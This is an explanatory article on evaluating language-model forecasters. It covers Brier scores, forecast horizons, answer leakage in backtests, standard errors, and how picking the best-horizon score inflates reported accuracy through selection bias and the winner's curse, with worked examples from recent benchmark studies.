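# Choosing a language model forecaster by its best-horizon accuracy: selection bias and multiple comparisons

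## How a language model is scored as a forecaster

A language model forecaster is a large language model that people ask for the probability of future events. Researchers test it by collecting its probabilities on many questions and comparing them with what happened. They usually test several models at once, often at several lengths of time before the event and over several date ranges, so a single model can have a dozen scores or more. The highest of these scores, on average, overstates the model's accuracy. Statisticians call this selection bias, the error that comes from choosing a score because it is high.

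### From a question to a score

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight models the same 287 questions, all posed as if on 1 July 2026. One was whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Each model received the same template, which gives the forecast date, the question, the resolution criteria and, in most cases, some background. The resolution criteria define what counts as Yes and which source settles it. The template also includes an instruction to use nothing published after the forecast date. The model replies with a probability between 0 and 1 and a short rationale.

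Working from memory, the models extrapolated a long run of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With a search tool, they found the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and news of accelerating inflation, and none gave a hold a probability above 0.30. The bank raised the rate, so the question resolved No, which counts as an outcome of 0 in the calculation.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome, averaged over questions:

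BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast on question i, yᵢ is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. On the Korean question, a forecast of 0.83 scores 0.83² = 0.69, and a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.09. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

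Accuracy is the cruder alternative. It counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5 and reports the share of right ones. The two measures can disagree, as an invented set of four questions shows:

| Outcome | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Timid forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (0) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.2025 |
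| No (0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Yes (1) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.2025 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.125** | | **0.2025** |
| **Accuracy** | **75%** | | **100%** | |

The timid forecaster gets every question right but has a much worse Brier score, because its probabilities stay close to 50%. Accuracy and the Brier score can also rank real models differently, though the gaps are smaller. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested models on prediction-market questions and found DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra on accuracy (66.0% against 64.2%) but slightly behind it on the Brier score (0.220 against 0.217).

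Researchers prefer the Brier score because it rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability it believes. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. Its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest, and therefore best, only when p equals q. Accuracy doesn't reward reporting the believed probability, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same credit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

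No forecaster can remove the leftover term, q(1 − q), by reporting a better probability, and its size depends on the questions. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A model therefore gets a better Brier score on a set of long shots than on a set of close calls, even if it is equally skilled at both. To adjust for this, some researchers use the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the prediction market's on the same questions. It is positive when the model beats the market.

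### Horizons, test periods, backtests and live evaluations

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the event or measurement that settles it. In *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a forecast is made at time T and the event resolves at T + h, where h is the horizon. The horizon was 15 days for the Korean rate decision and ranges from 1.8 to 184 days across the whole set that Wang and colleagues built. Some benchmarks repeat one question at several horizons. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses eight, from a week to ten years.

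An accuracy figure means little without its horizon. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), agents were right about 62–65% of the time when they forecast early in a question's life and about 77–80% of the time one day before resolution. Forecasts do not always improve as the event approaches, however; Tao and colleagues found that Brier scores stayed roughly flat.

The test period is the span of calendar time the scored questions come from. For Tao and colleagues, it was two weeks in September 2026. A seven-day forecast made in March has the same horizon as one made in September, but the two belong to different test periods, with different news and perhaps a different mix of easy and hard questions.

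Tests also differ in whether the outcomes were known when the test began. In a live evaluation, models forecast events that are still undecided. Paleka and colleagues consider this ideal, but it can take months or years. A backtest uses past events whose outcomes are already known, so it gives scores at once. The Korean question comes from a backtest.

Testing a model on settled questions is fast, but the answers can leak. Tao and colleagues measured this on 60 settled questions by repeating their searches after the outcomes were known, with the search services' own date filters on. One service still returned pages that all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those pages, against 0.224 with search results saved while the questions were open. A model can also remember the outcome from its training data. Tan and colleagues found that performance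 on stock-market trends was 147% higher, in relative terms, on data from before the models' training cut-offs than on later data.

Leakage raises a score before anyone selects a result. Selection bias adds to that error when someone compares the finished scores and picks one, so even a flawless live evaluation doesn't prevent it.

### How far to trust a single score

A model's score depends partly on which questions are in the test. The standard error measures this dependence as the typical distance between the score on one sample of questions and the score the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. For an accuracy a, this becomes √(a(1 − a)/n).

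GPT-5.6 Terra was 64.2% accurate on 144 questions, so the standard error is √(0.642 × 0.358/144), or about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 56% to 72%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the model's underlying accuracy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy of 66.0% is well inside GPT-5.6 Terra's interval.

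One model may be better than another even if their intervals overlap. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the standard error of the question-by-question differences in their scores. This is usually smaller than a standard error that treats the two scores as independent, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Tao and colleagues compared Brier scores this way and found no significant differences among the three top-ranked models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly behind.

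A p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if there were no real difference. For example, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of searching and found that the same one did better for all eight models. If each comparison were a coin toss, all eight would agree with probability 0.008. The forecasting platform Metaculus reports 0.004 for eight wins out of eight in its own comparison because it counted agreement in one direction only. Such figures somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the eight comparisons use the same questions and so are not independent.

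The simple formula for a standard error treats every question as an independent draw, so it can understate the error when questions are related. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula. Forecasting questions are related when they depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. One lucky guess about the presidential election would improve its answers to a large share of them.

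*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using confidence intervals based on a normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Splitting a forecasting test by horizon often leaves fewer questions than that in each group. The set that Tao and colleagues scored had only 21 questions with horizons of two to five days. At an accuracy of 60%, 21 questions give a standard error of nearly 11 points and a normal-approximation 95% interval from about 39% to 81%.

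### The grid of scores

Splitting results by model, horizon and test period produces a grid, with a separate score in each cell. Three models tested at three horizons fill nine cells for one test period and 36 for four.

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) reports a grid of this kind. Ten models with web search forecast 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life, from just after opening to just before closing, which gives 50 cells of 150 forecasts each. The points are fractions of a market's life, and the markets lasted from 2 to 337 days, so each column mixes quite different horizons in days. At the earliest point, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier skill score of +0.167, comfortably better than the market. Its score pooled over all five points was −0.068, slightly worse than the market. At the last point, every model did much worse than the market, with Gemini 3 Pro the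 closest to it. A reader who saw only the +0.167 would misjudge how Claude Opus 4.5 did overall. Lee and colleagues present their figures as descriptive and give no confidence intervals.

An invented table makes the problem easier to see. Three models forecast at three horizons over one test period, and each cell holds an accuracy:

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | Average | Best-horizon score |
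|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 61% | 58% | 61.0% | 64% |
| B | 60% | 59% | 57% | 58.7% | 60% |
| C | 57% | 56% | 68% | 60.3% | 68% |

The last column gives each model's best-horizon score, which is its score at the horizon where it did best, chosen after the results were in. Model A ranks first by average score, but C ranks first by best-horizon score despite coming last at two of the three horizons. With 100 questions per cell, the standard error of C's 68% would be 4.7 points, so the figure is compatible with an underlying accuracy of 60% and a lucky draw of questions. It is equally compatible with C being really good at long horizons, and we can't tell which is true from the table alone.

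In real results too, a model can have the highest score at one horizon without leading overall. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task led overall, scoring 56.4 on short horizons and 52.3 on long ones. GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 on short horizons, but its 57.4 on long ones was higher than either of the trained model's scores.

### Choosing a model and quoting its accuracy

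People use such a table to choose a model and to report how accurate it is. They may choose a worse forecaster than they could have had, and they may report an accuracy that is too high, which could lead them or their readers to trust the forecasts more than they should.

The choice of model and the accuracy reported for it can each be wrong without the other being wrong. Suppose a user needs only 90-day forecasts, and the underlying accuracies at 90 days are 62% for C and 58% for A and B. A user who picks C and reports its accuracy as 68% has chosen the best model but overstated its accuracy by six points. If C's underlying accuracy were instead 57%, choosing it would be a mistake, but would lose only one point of accuracy, while the reported 68% would be eleven points too high. In both cases, testing C on new questions would correct the reported accuracy but would not make C a better model.

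Errors in the scores also matter less for choosing a model than for quoting its accuracy, because the choice depends only on differences between scores. If a test happens to contain easy questions, every model's score goes up and the order may well survive, but the quoted accuracy is inflated. Paleka and colleagues consider ranking models the main purpose of public benchmarks, and note that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of questions. They add that leaks can distort the ranking too, if some models exploit them more than others.

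Some forecasting studies separate backtesting from formal hypothesis testing from the start. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) reports a backtest over nine consecutive periods between July 2022 and July 2024. It labels the results "not confirmatory", even though the models scored on each period were not trained on data from that period, and reserves its formal hypothesis tests for a separate holdout.

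## Why the best of many scores is too high

A model's score depends on its underlying accuracy and on luck in the draw of questions. For the cell numbered i,

Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score, μᵢ is the underlying accuracy and εᵢ is the error. In a fair test the error averages zero over many repetitions, so a score is right on average if someone named the cell before seeing the results. The highest score in a table is another matter. A cell can come top because μᵢ is high or because εᵢ is high, so anyone who picks the top cell tends to pick a lucky one.

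Two scores are enough to produce the effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints an example from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), adapted here to forecasting. Suppose two models both have an underlying accuracy of 60%, and each scores either 55% or 65% with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but at least one of the two models scores 65% three times out of four, so the higher score averages 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 55 = 62.5%. The extra 2.5 points come entirely from picking the higher score.

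Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that selection never makes a score too low on average. Let w be the cell with the highest score and b the cell with the highest underlying accuracy. Then

X_w − μ_w ≥ X_w − μ_b ≥ X_b − μ_b

The first step holds because μ_b is at least as large as μ_w, and the second because X_w is at least as large as X_b. The last term averages zero because the scores do not affect which cell is b. The first term, the amount by which the winning score overstates the winner's accuracy, is at least as large as the last, so it averages zero or more. It averages exactly zero only if the best cell always gets the top score. The proof does not require independent errors, equally good models or a particular error distribution.

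### How the inflation grows with the number of scores

Suppose K cells have the same underlying accuracy, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ. If a single error falls below x with probability F(x), all K errors fall below x with probability F(x)ᴷ. For ten cells, this probability is one half when F(x) is 0.933, which corresponds to x = 1.5σ. The best of ten equally good cells therefore scores at least 1.5 standard errors too high half the time, compared with 7% of the time for a single cell.

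The average of the highest error has no simple formula for general K, but computers can calculate it to any accuracy. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws. The table below compares some of these values with a common upper bound, σ√(2 ln K), for σ = 1.

| Number of scores (K) | Average highest error, in standard errors | Upper bound √(2 ln K) | Bound too high by |
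|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 19% |

Most of the inflation in the best score comes from the first few comparisons. Going from one score to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, and going from ten to 200 adds only 1.21 more. Quadrupling the number of questions per cell halves the standard error and therefore the inflation.

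*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) outlines a short derivation of the bound. For any positive number t, exp(t × highest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all K errors. Each term in that sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the sum averages K exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the highest error averages at most (ln K)/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K). Adding up all K terms when only the largest matters makes the bound loose, but it also makes the bound hold whether or not the errors are independent.

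The bound is a poor estimate of the inflation. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, find that it is still about 6% too high for a billion draws and recommend against using it as an approximation. They instead propose the value that a single draw from the normal curve exceeds with probability 0.56/K, which any spreadsheet can compute. For 50 scores, this gives 2.28, compared with the exact value of 2.25.

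### Two hundred cells of equal skill

Suppose a researcher tests ten models at five horizons over four test periods, with 100 questions in each of the 200 cells. Every model has an underlying accuracy of 60% in every cell. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent and approximately normal, the highest of the 200 scores should be about 2.75 standard errors above 60%, or 73.5%. An exact binomial calculation gives 73.1%.

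A cell chosen in advance has only a 2.5% chance of scoring 70% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 200 cells does so is above 99%. The usual 95% confidence interval around 73.5%, about 65% to 82%, does not contain the true figure. The formula for that interval assumes that the cell was not chosen for its score.

Lower Brier scores are better, so the best of many scores is biased downward. If every cell has an underlying Brier score of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.02. The best of 200 independent cells would then average about 0.165, which a reader could easily mistake for a large improvement.

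### Shared questions and similar models

In a real grid the errors are usually positively correlated. Models usually answer the same questions, so a surprising outcome worsens most of their scores at once. Models with similar training data, or with access to the same news, also tend to make the same mistakes. This correlation means the best score tends to beat the rest by less than it would if the errors were independent.

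The effect is simplest to calculate if every pair of cells has the same correlation, ρ. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all cells, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to the cell, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The common part moves every score up or down together and averages zero, so only the specific part inflates the top score on average. The average inflation is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the best score among the 200 cells should average 60 + 0.707 × 2.75 × 4.9, or about 69.5%.

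The effective number of comparisons expresses this as a count. It is the number of independent scores that would produce the same inflation.

| Correlation between cells | Expected best score | Effective number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 200 |
| 0.2 | 72.0% | about 87 |
| 0.5 | 69.5% | about 24 |
| 0.8 | 66.0% | about 6 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 1 |

Even 24 effective comparisons leave the best score nearly ten points too high, because most of the inflation comes from the first few.

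A single correlation for the whole grid is a simplification. Two models answering the same questions probably have strongly correlated errors, while the same model's errors in two distant test periods may be only weakly correlated. If all ten models gave identical answers, the grid would contain only 20 different scores, one for each combination of horizon and period, and an eleventh identical model would add none. If those 20 scores are independent, the best should be about 69.1%.

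Correlation lowers the average inflation, but the common part of the error remains. At a correlation of 0.5, it has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so an easy set of questions could raise all 200 scores by that much. The top score would then be too high because of both selection and the easy questions, and comparing it with the other scores in the table wouldn't reveal either problem.

Relationships between questions within a cell have the opposite effect. They make each score noisier, as if it came from fewer questions, and so increase the selection bias. Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, estimates the selection bias in a backtest as roughly σ√(2 ln M / T_eff), where M is the number of candidates, σ is the standard deviation of a single result and T_eff is the effective number of independent results behind each score. If 100 related questions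 carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error in the example rises to 6.9 points, and the best of 200 independent cells should score about 79%. A grid of related scores can therefore be more or less misleading than a grid of independent ones, depending on whether the relationships are mainly between cells or within them.

### When the models really differ

Some models are better than others, and one that is far better than the rest will usually score highest. In their correction to the 2006 article, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculate how often the best of three options gets the highest estimate when the true values are evenly spaced and the estimates have independent, normal errors. The table below converts their results to accuracies with a standard error of 4.9 points, as in the example of 200 cells.

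| True gap between neighbouring models | Chance that the top scorer is the best model | Average overstatement of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 33% | 4.2 points |
| 2.0 points | 50% | 3.8 points |
| 4.9 points | 73% | 2.6 points |
| 9.8 points | 92% | 1.0 point |
| 14.7 points | 98% | 0.3 points |

The 33% in the first row means little, since all three models there are equally good. The original article gave much lower figures for the overstatement because of an error in the simulation. At a gap of one standard error, it gave 0.22 standard errors instead of the correct 0.54. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old figures.

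Selection bias is larger when the models are close in accuracy. If neighbouring models are two points apart, the top scorer is the best model only half the time, and its score is too high by nearly four points. Choosing the wrong model then lowers accuracy by only two or four points, and if the models are equal, the choice doesn't affect accuracy. When the gaps are large, luck rarely changes the order, and the winner's score needs little correction. Leading models are often close. Tao and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference among their top three.

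Adding more models also makes the best one less likely to get the top score. Suppose that one model has an underlying accuracy of 65% and nine others have 60%, with 100 questions each and independent errors. The better model gets the top score only about 35% of the time. Each of the others does so only about 7% of the time, but together they usually beat it to the top. With 400 questions each, the better model gets the top score about 69% of the time. In general, if the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the models, the top scorer is more likely than any other model to be the best, but that probability may still be low.

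Giving every model the same questions makes the choice more reliable and the winning score less inflated, because errors the models share cancel in the comparison. If two models have a true gap of d, the better one scores higher with probability Φ(d / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. With a gap of five points and 100 questions, that probability is 76% if the errors are independent and 85% if their correlation is 0.5.

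A wider search can both find a better model and inflate its score. Xue tested this with 96 configurations of forecasting networks (not language models) on artificial data, repeatedly drawing some at random and picking the one with the lowest squared error on a historical validation period. As the number drawn rose from one to 96, the winner's error on that period fell from 0.068 to 0.0375. On later data, in which the relationships between the inputs had changed, the winner's error fell from 0.760 to 0.606 with 16 candidates, then rose to 0.633 with all 96. The early improvement was real, because the search discarded bad configurations. Selection bias does not explain most of the gap between the two periods, since the later error was already about 11 times the validation error with a single candidate and no selection. A clearer sign of selection bias is that, beyond 16 candidates, the validation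 score kept improving while the forecasts on later data got slightly worse.

The top score is also too high as an estimate of the best model's accuracy, whichever model that is, because it is never lower than that model's own score and is sometimes higher. *Estimating Maximum Expected Value Through Gaussian Approximation* notes that no unbiased estimator of this quantity exists. Taking the highest average gives large overestimates, while cross-validation, which uses separate parts of the data for choosing and measuring, gives underestimates.

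### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The idea that a winning estimate tends to be too high comes from the oil industry. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, described it in a 1971 article on bidding for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, the term "winner's curse" first appeared in that article. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued, even if their estimates are right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* later built a formal model of this argument and found that it holds much more generally. The three engineers remarked that a company may feel fine about beating two or three rivals but should feel ill about beating 50. The winner's expected overestimate grows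 with the number of bidders, just as the expected maximum grows with K in the table of expected maxima.

According to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988), the curse requires an object with a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every bidder, and bidders who fail to allow for what winning implies about their estimates. In the severe version, the winner pays more than the object is worth. In the milder version, the object is worth less than the winner estimated, though the winner may still make a profit. Fully rational bidders avoid both by bidding less.

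Real bidders often bid too much. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, about $2 more than the jars were worth. The evidence from oil leases is less clear. One analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, while another, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found profits. Even in the second analysis, 12 of 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

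Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse can arise when one person estimates the values of several options and chooses the highest estimate. It doesn't require an auction or a common value. If each estimate is unbiased given the true values, meaning it would be right on average without selection, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average unless the truly best option always comes top. As with the winner's curse, the chooser can avoid this disappointment by allowing for selection in advance, for instance by shrinking the estimates towards a prior expectation.

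Someone who picks a language model from a table of scores faces the situation Smith and Winkler describe, because the models may have different underlying accuracies and there is no auction. The example of 200 equally accurate cells is closer to the oil auction, because all 200 scores estimate the same value. Paleka and colleagues use "winner's curse" more broadly, for a top-ranked forecaster whose score overstates its ability. Most discussions of benchmarks use the term this way too.

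### Why variable forecasters top rankings

So far every score has had the same amount of noise. When some scores are noisier than others, the noisier ones rank first more often than their accuracy justifies. Suppose ten forecasters have the same underlying accuracy and independent, normal errors, but one has a standard error twice as large as the others'. It finishes first about 24% of the time, instead of the 10% it would with equal noise. It also finishes last about 24% of the time, but someone who reads only the top of the table won't see that. A cell with fewer questions has the same advantage because its score is noisier.

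A forecaster's scores can also vary because of how it makes its forecasts. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, many answers depend on the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both possible winners and averages the two, weighted by each candidate's chances. A gambler assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question accordingly. In an even race, the gambler is equally likely to do very well or very badly.

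They work through a simplified version with coin flips. A hidden fair coin decides whether every event in the test has a two-thirds chance of happening or a one-third chance. One forecaster always answers 2/3, a second always answers 1/3, and a third answers 1/2, which is the correct probability for anyone who cannot see the hidden coin. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score gives the same order:

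| Forecast on every question | Brier score if events are likely | Brier score if events are unlikely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | **0.250** |

The third forecaster has the best average score, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the gamblers has a better expected score. With 100 questions, the third forecaster finishes first only if between 42 and 58 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 4%. Adding more questions of the same kind would lower its chances further, because all the questions depend on the same coin.

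The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe if they want the best score on average, but not if they want to finish first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right.

Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models gamble in this way, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. But a model can benefit without having a strategy. If a researcher tests many models with different political leanings, some will lean towards whatever happens, and one of those is likely to score highest. Its confidence will look like skill until a test includes an event that goes against its leaning.

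## Choosing among forecast horizons

Scores at long horizons are often based on few questions, because a question settles only once its horizon has passed. This makes the scores noisy, and noisy scores tend to top rankings. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, models forecast the returns of S&P 500 stocks over eight horizons, from one trading day to 126 (about six months). The test has 73 tasks at ten days but only 22 at 126 days. If individual task scores vary equally at both horizons, the standard error of the 126-day score is 1.8 times that of the ten-day score.

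Long-horizon questions also tend to be older. The stock data end on 30 September 2026, so a 126-day forecast had to start by the end of March to settle by then. The last test period runs from March to June, so all seven of its 126-day tasks date from March, while its one-day tasks can come from any of the four months. Comparing horizons within that period therefore partly means comparing different months.

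Some horizons are harder to forecast than others. A model that is right 60% of the time at 90 days may be more impressive than one that is right 65% of the time at seven days, so picking the highest raw score can mean picking the easiest horizon. A model's lead over a baseline, such as a prediction market or the average of all the models, is more informative than its raw score if both are measured at the same horizon.

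Finally, forecasts at different horizons often cover the same events. If a central bank's decision surprises everyone, a model may get it wrong at seven, 30 and 90 days. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2019) simulated this dependence across 20 horizons, using two simple time-series models as a guide. It set the correlation between errors at 0.60 for the first and second horizons, 0.95 for the 19th and 20th, and 0.10 for the first and 20th. With errors correlated like this, a model has far fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky score.

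### Ten equal models at two horizons

Suppose ten models are equally good. Each answers 400 questions at a short horizon, where the underlying accuracy is 60%, and 25 at a long horizon, where it is 55%. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, which has very different consequences at the two horizons:

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per model | 400 | 25 |
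| Underlying accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Expected best of ten scores | about 64% | about 70% |
| Average overstatement | about 4 points | about 15 points |

The highest of the 20 scores comes from the long horizon about 86% of the time, so someone who picks it will usually report the horizon with less evidence, where every model's true accuracy is lower. If both horizons had 400 questions, the expected best score at the long horizon would be about 59%, and the highest score would almost always come from the short horizon.

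Correlated errors reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the ten models' errors at each horizon had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best scores would be about 63% and 66%.

The same thing can happen with a single model. With these question counts, a model whose true accuracy is five points lower at the long horizon than at the short one still scores higher at the long horizon about 31% of the time. Its developer could then easily conclude that it is best at long-range forecasting.

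### A stock-forecasting test with two different winners

The stock study compared general-purpose models with two models that the researchers had trained for the task, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model could look up prices, indicators and news available on the decision date before forecasting a return. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. Otherwise the score is

100 × 2 min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|)

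where p is the forecast return and y is the actual one. If a stock rises by 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75 and a forecast of +0.5% scores 18. The researchers ran each model three times on the same 396 tasks and averaged the results.

| Model | Short horizons (1–10 days, 232 tasks) | Long horizons (21–126 days, 164 tasks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B | 56.4 | 52.3 | **54.7** |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | **57.4** | 52.4 |
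| Trained 8B | 49.3 | 43.7 | 47.0 |

Choosing by best-horizon score would favor GLM-5.3 by one point, even though the 30B model leads by 2.3 points overall. Reporting GLM-5.3's best-horizon score of 57.4 as its general accuracy would overstate its overall score by five points.

The study gives no confidence intervals for the scores by horizon, but their range and average put an upper limit on the standard error. Scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 57.4 can't have a standard deviation above about 49.5, so with 164 independent tasks the standard error is at most 3.9 points. The true standard error is probably lower, but a one-point gap between two cells with different tasks is still weak evidence that one model is better.

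The "long" category is also broad. Of its 164 tasks, 107 have horizons of 21 or 42 trading days, so GLM-5.3's score is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts six months ahead.

Task selection also affected the scores. The researchers kept a task only if the evidence available on the decision date supported the price move that followed, which left 130 of 412 candidates in the last test period. GLM-5.3 scored 28.1 on the selected tasks and 19.3 on all the candidates, the lowest of six forecasters in both cases. The trained 30B model scored 54.2 and 35.2, and a simple momentum rule scored 42.5 and 28.3. These figures combine all horizons, so GLM-5.3 may still have done well on the long ones. But someone who chose it for its best-horizon score and then used it for every horizon would have done badly in that period.

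GLM-5.3 averaged about 64 over the first two periods and 28.1 in the last. The model came out in August 2026, when many of the earlier outcomes were already public, so it may have memorized some of them during training. The study does not test this explanation.

### A lead that disappears a day earlier

The gap between horizons can be as short as a day. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced LiveMacroEval, a live evaluation of language models on 16 American economic indicators. Four models with web search produced hourly nowcasts, which are estimates of an indicator before its official release. The releases ran from December 2025 to May 2026.

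The main measure converts each nowcast into a predicted movement in American share prices. It starts with the difference between the nowcast and the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, then multiplies this by the market's usual reaction to a surprise in that indicator. The score is

(SS_consensus − SS_model) / (SS_consensus + SS_model)

where each SS is a sum of squared errors in predicting the market's movement around the releases. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the consensus, which by definition predicts no surprise and so no movement. A positive score means it did better.

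Zhao and colleagues calculated this score in several ways. The headline result uses each model's last nowcast before the release. A second version averages the scores from each model's last five nowcasts, which go back up to about six hours. A third compares each model's median nowcast from the day before the release with the consensus at the end of that day.

| Model | Last nowcast | Average over last five nowcasts | Median from the day before |
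|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **+0.004** | **−0.010** | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | **−0.007** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 |

GPT-5 leads in the first two columns and Qwen3-235B in the third. This change in leader is well within the uncertainty, since Qwen3-235B's 90% interval in the third column (−0.033 to +0.009) includes GPT-5's score. Zhao and colleagues describe both models as level with the consensus. They also scored the nowcasts from three and seven days before each release, but they report only the one-day results in the paper and leave the others to supplementary materials.

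Even these intervals are probably too narrow for ranking the models. They allow for uncertainty about how strongly the market reacts to each indicator, but hold the nowcasts and the releases fixed. A different six months of economic news could change the scores by more than the intervals suggest. Consumer price index (CPI) inflation makes up a third of the total weight, and the evaluation covers only five CPI releases.

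For one of those releases, the most accurate model depended on when the nowcasts were made. Official figures published on 10 April put March inflation at 3.3%. Between 2 and 7 April, GPT-5's median nowcast was 2.5%, the least accurate of the four models, while Qwen3-235B's was 3.1%, the most accurate. GPT-5 then revised its estimate upwards, and its last nowcast was exactly 3.3%, the most accurate of the four, compared with 3.2% for Qwen3-235B.

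Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell most between the first and third columns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its last nowcasts used information that arrived late. However, about 70% of the fall appears by the second column, which goes back only a few hours. Random variation between nowcasts could also explain much of the fall.

### Testing a difference at one horizon

The standard way to compare two forecasters at a single horizon is the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995. For each event t, let

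d_t = L₁,t − L₂,t

where L₁,t and L₂,t are the two forecasters' losses, such as their squared errors. A positive d_t means that forecaster 2 did better. The test statistic is

DM = √T × d̄ / σ̂

where T is the number of events, d̄ is the average difference and σ̂ is an estimate of the differences' long-run standard deviation. In a large sample, if the two forecasters are equally good on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore declares forecaster 2 better if DM exceeds 1.645.

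The long-run standard deviation accounts for relationships between events that are close in time. Its square is the variance of the differences plus twice the sum of their covariances at every time lag. If the events are unrelated, the covariances are zero and the test is essentially the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends.

This adjustment matters more at longer horizons because the forecast windows overlap. Two 90-day forecasts made a week apart share 83 days of news, so one unexpected event can make both wrong. In Quaedvlieg's simulations, the correlation between successive losses rises from zero at the first horizon to 0.87 at the 20th. At that level, 500 successive forecasts carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. A long horizon can therefore provide much less evidence than a short one with the same number of questions.

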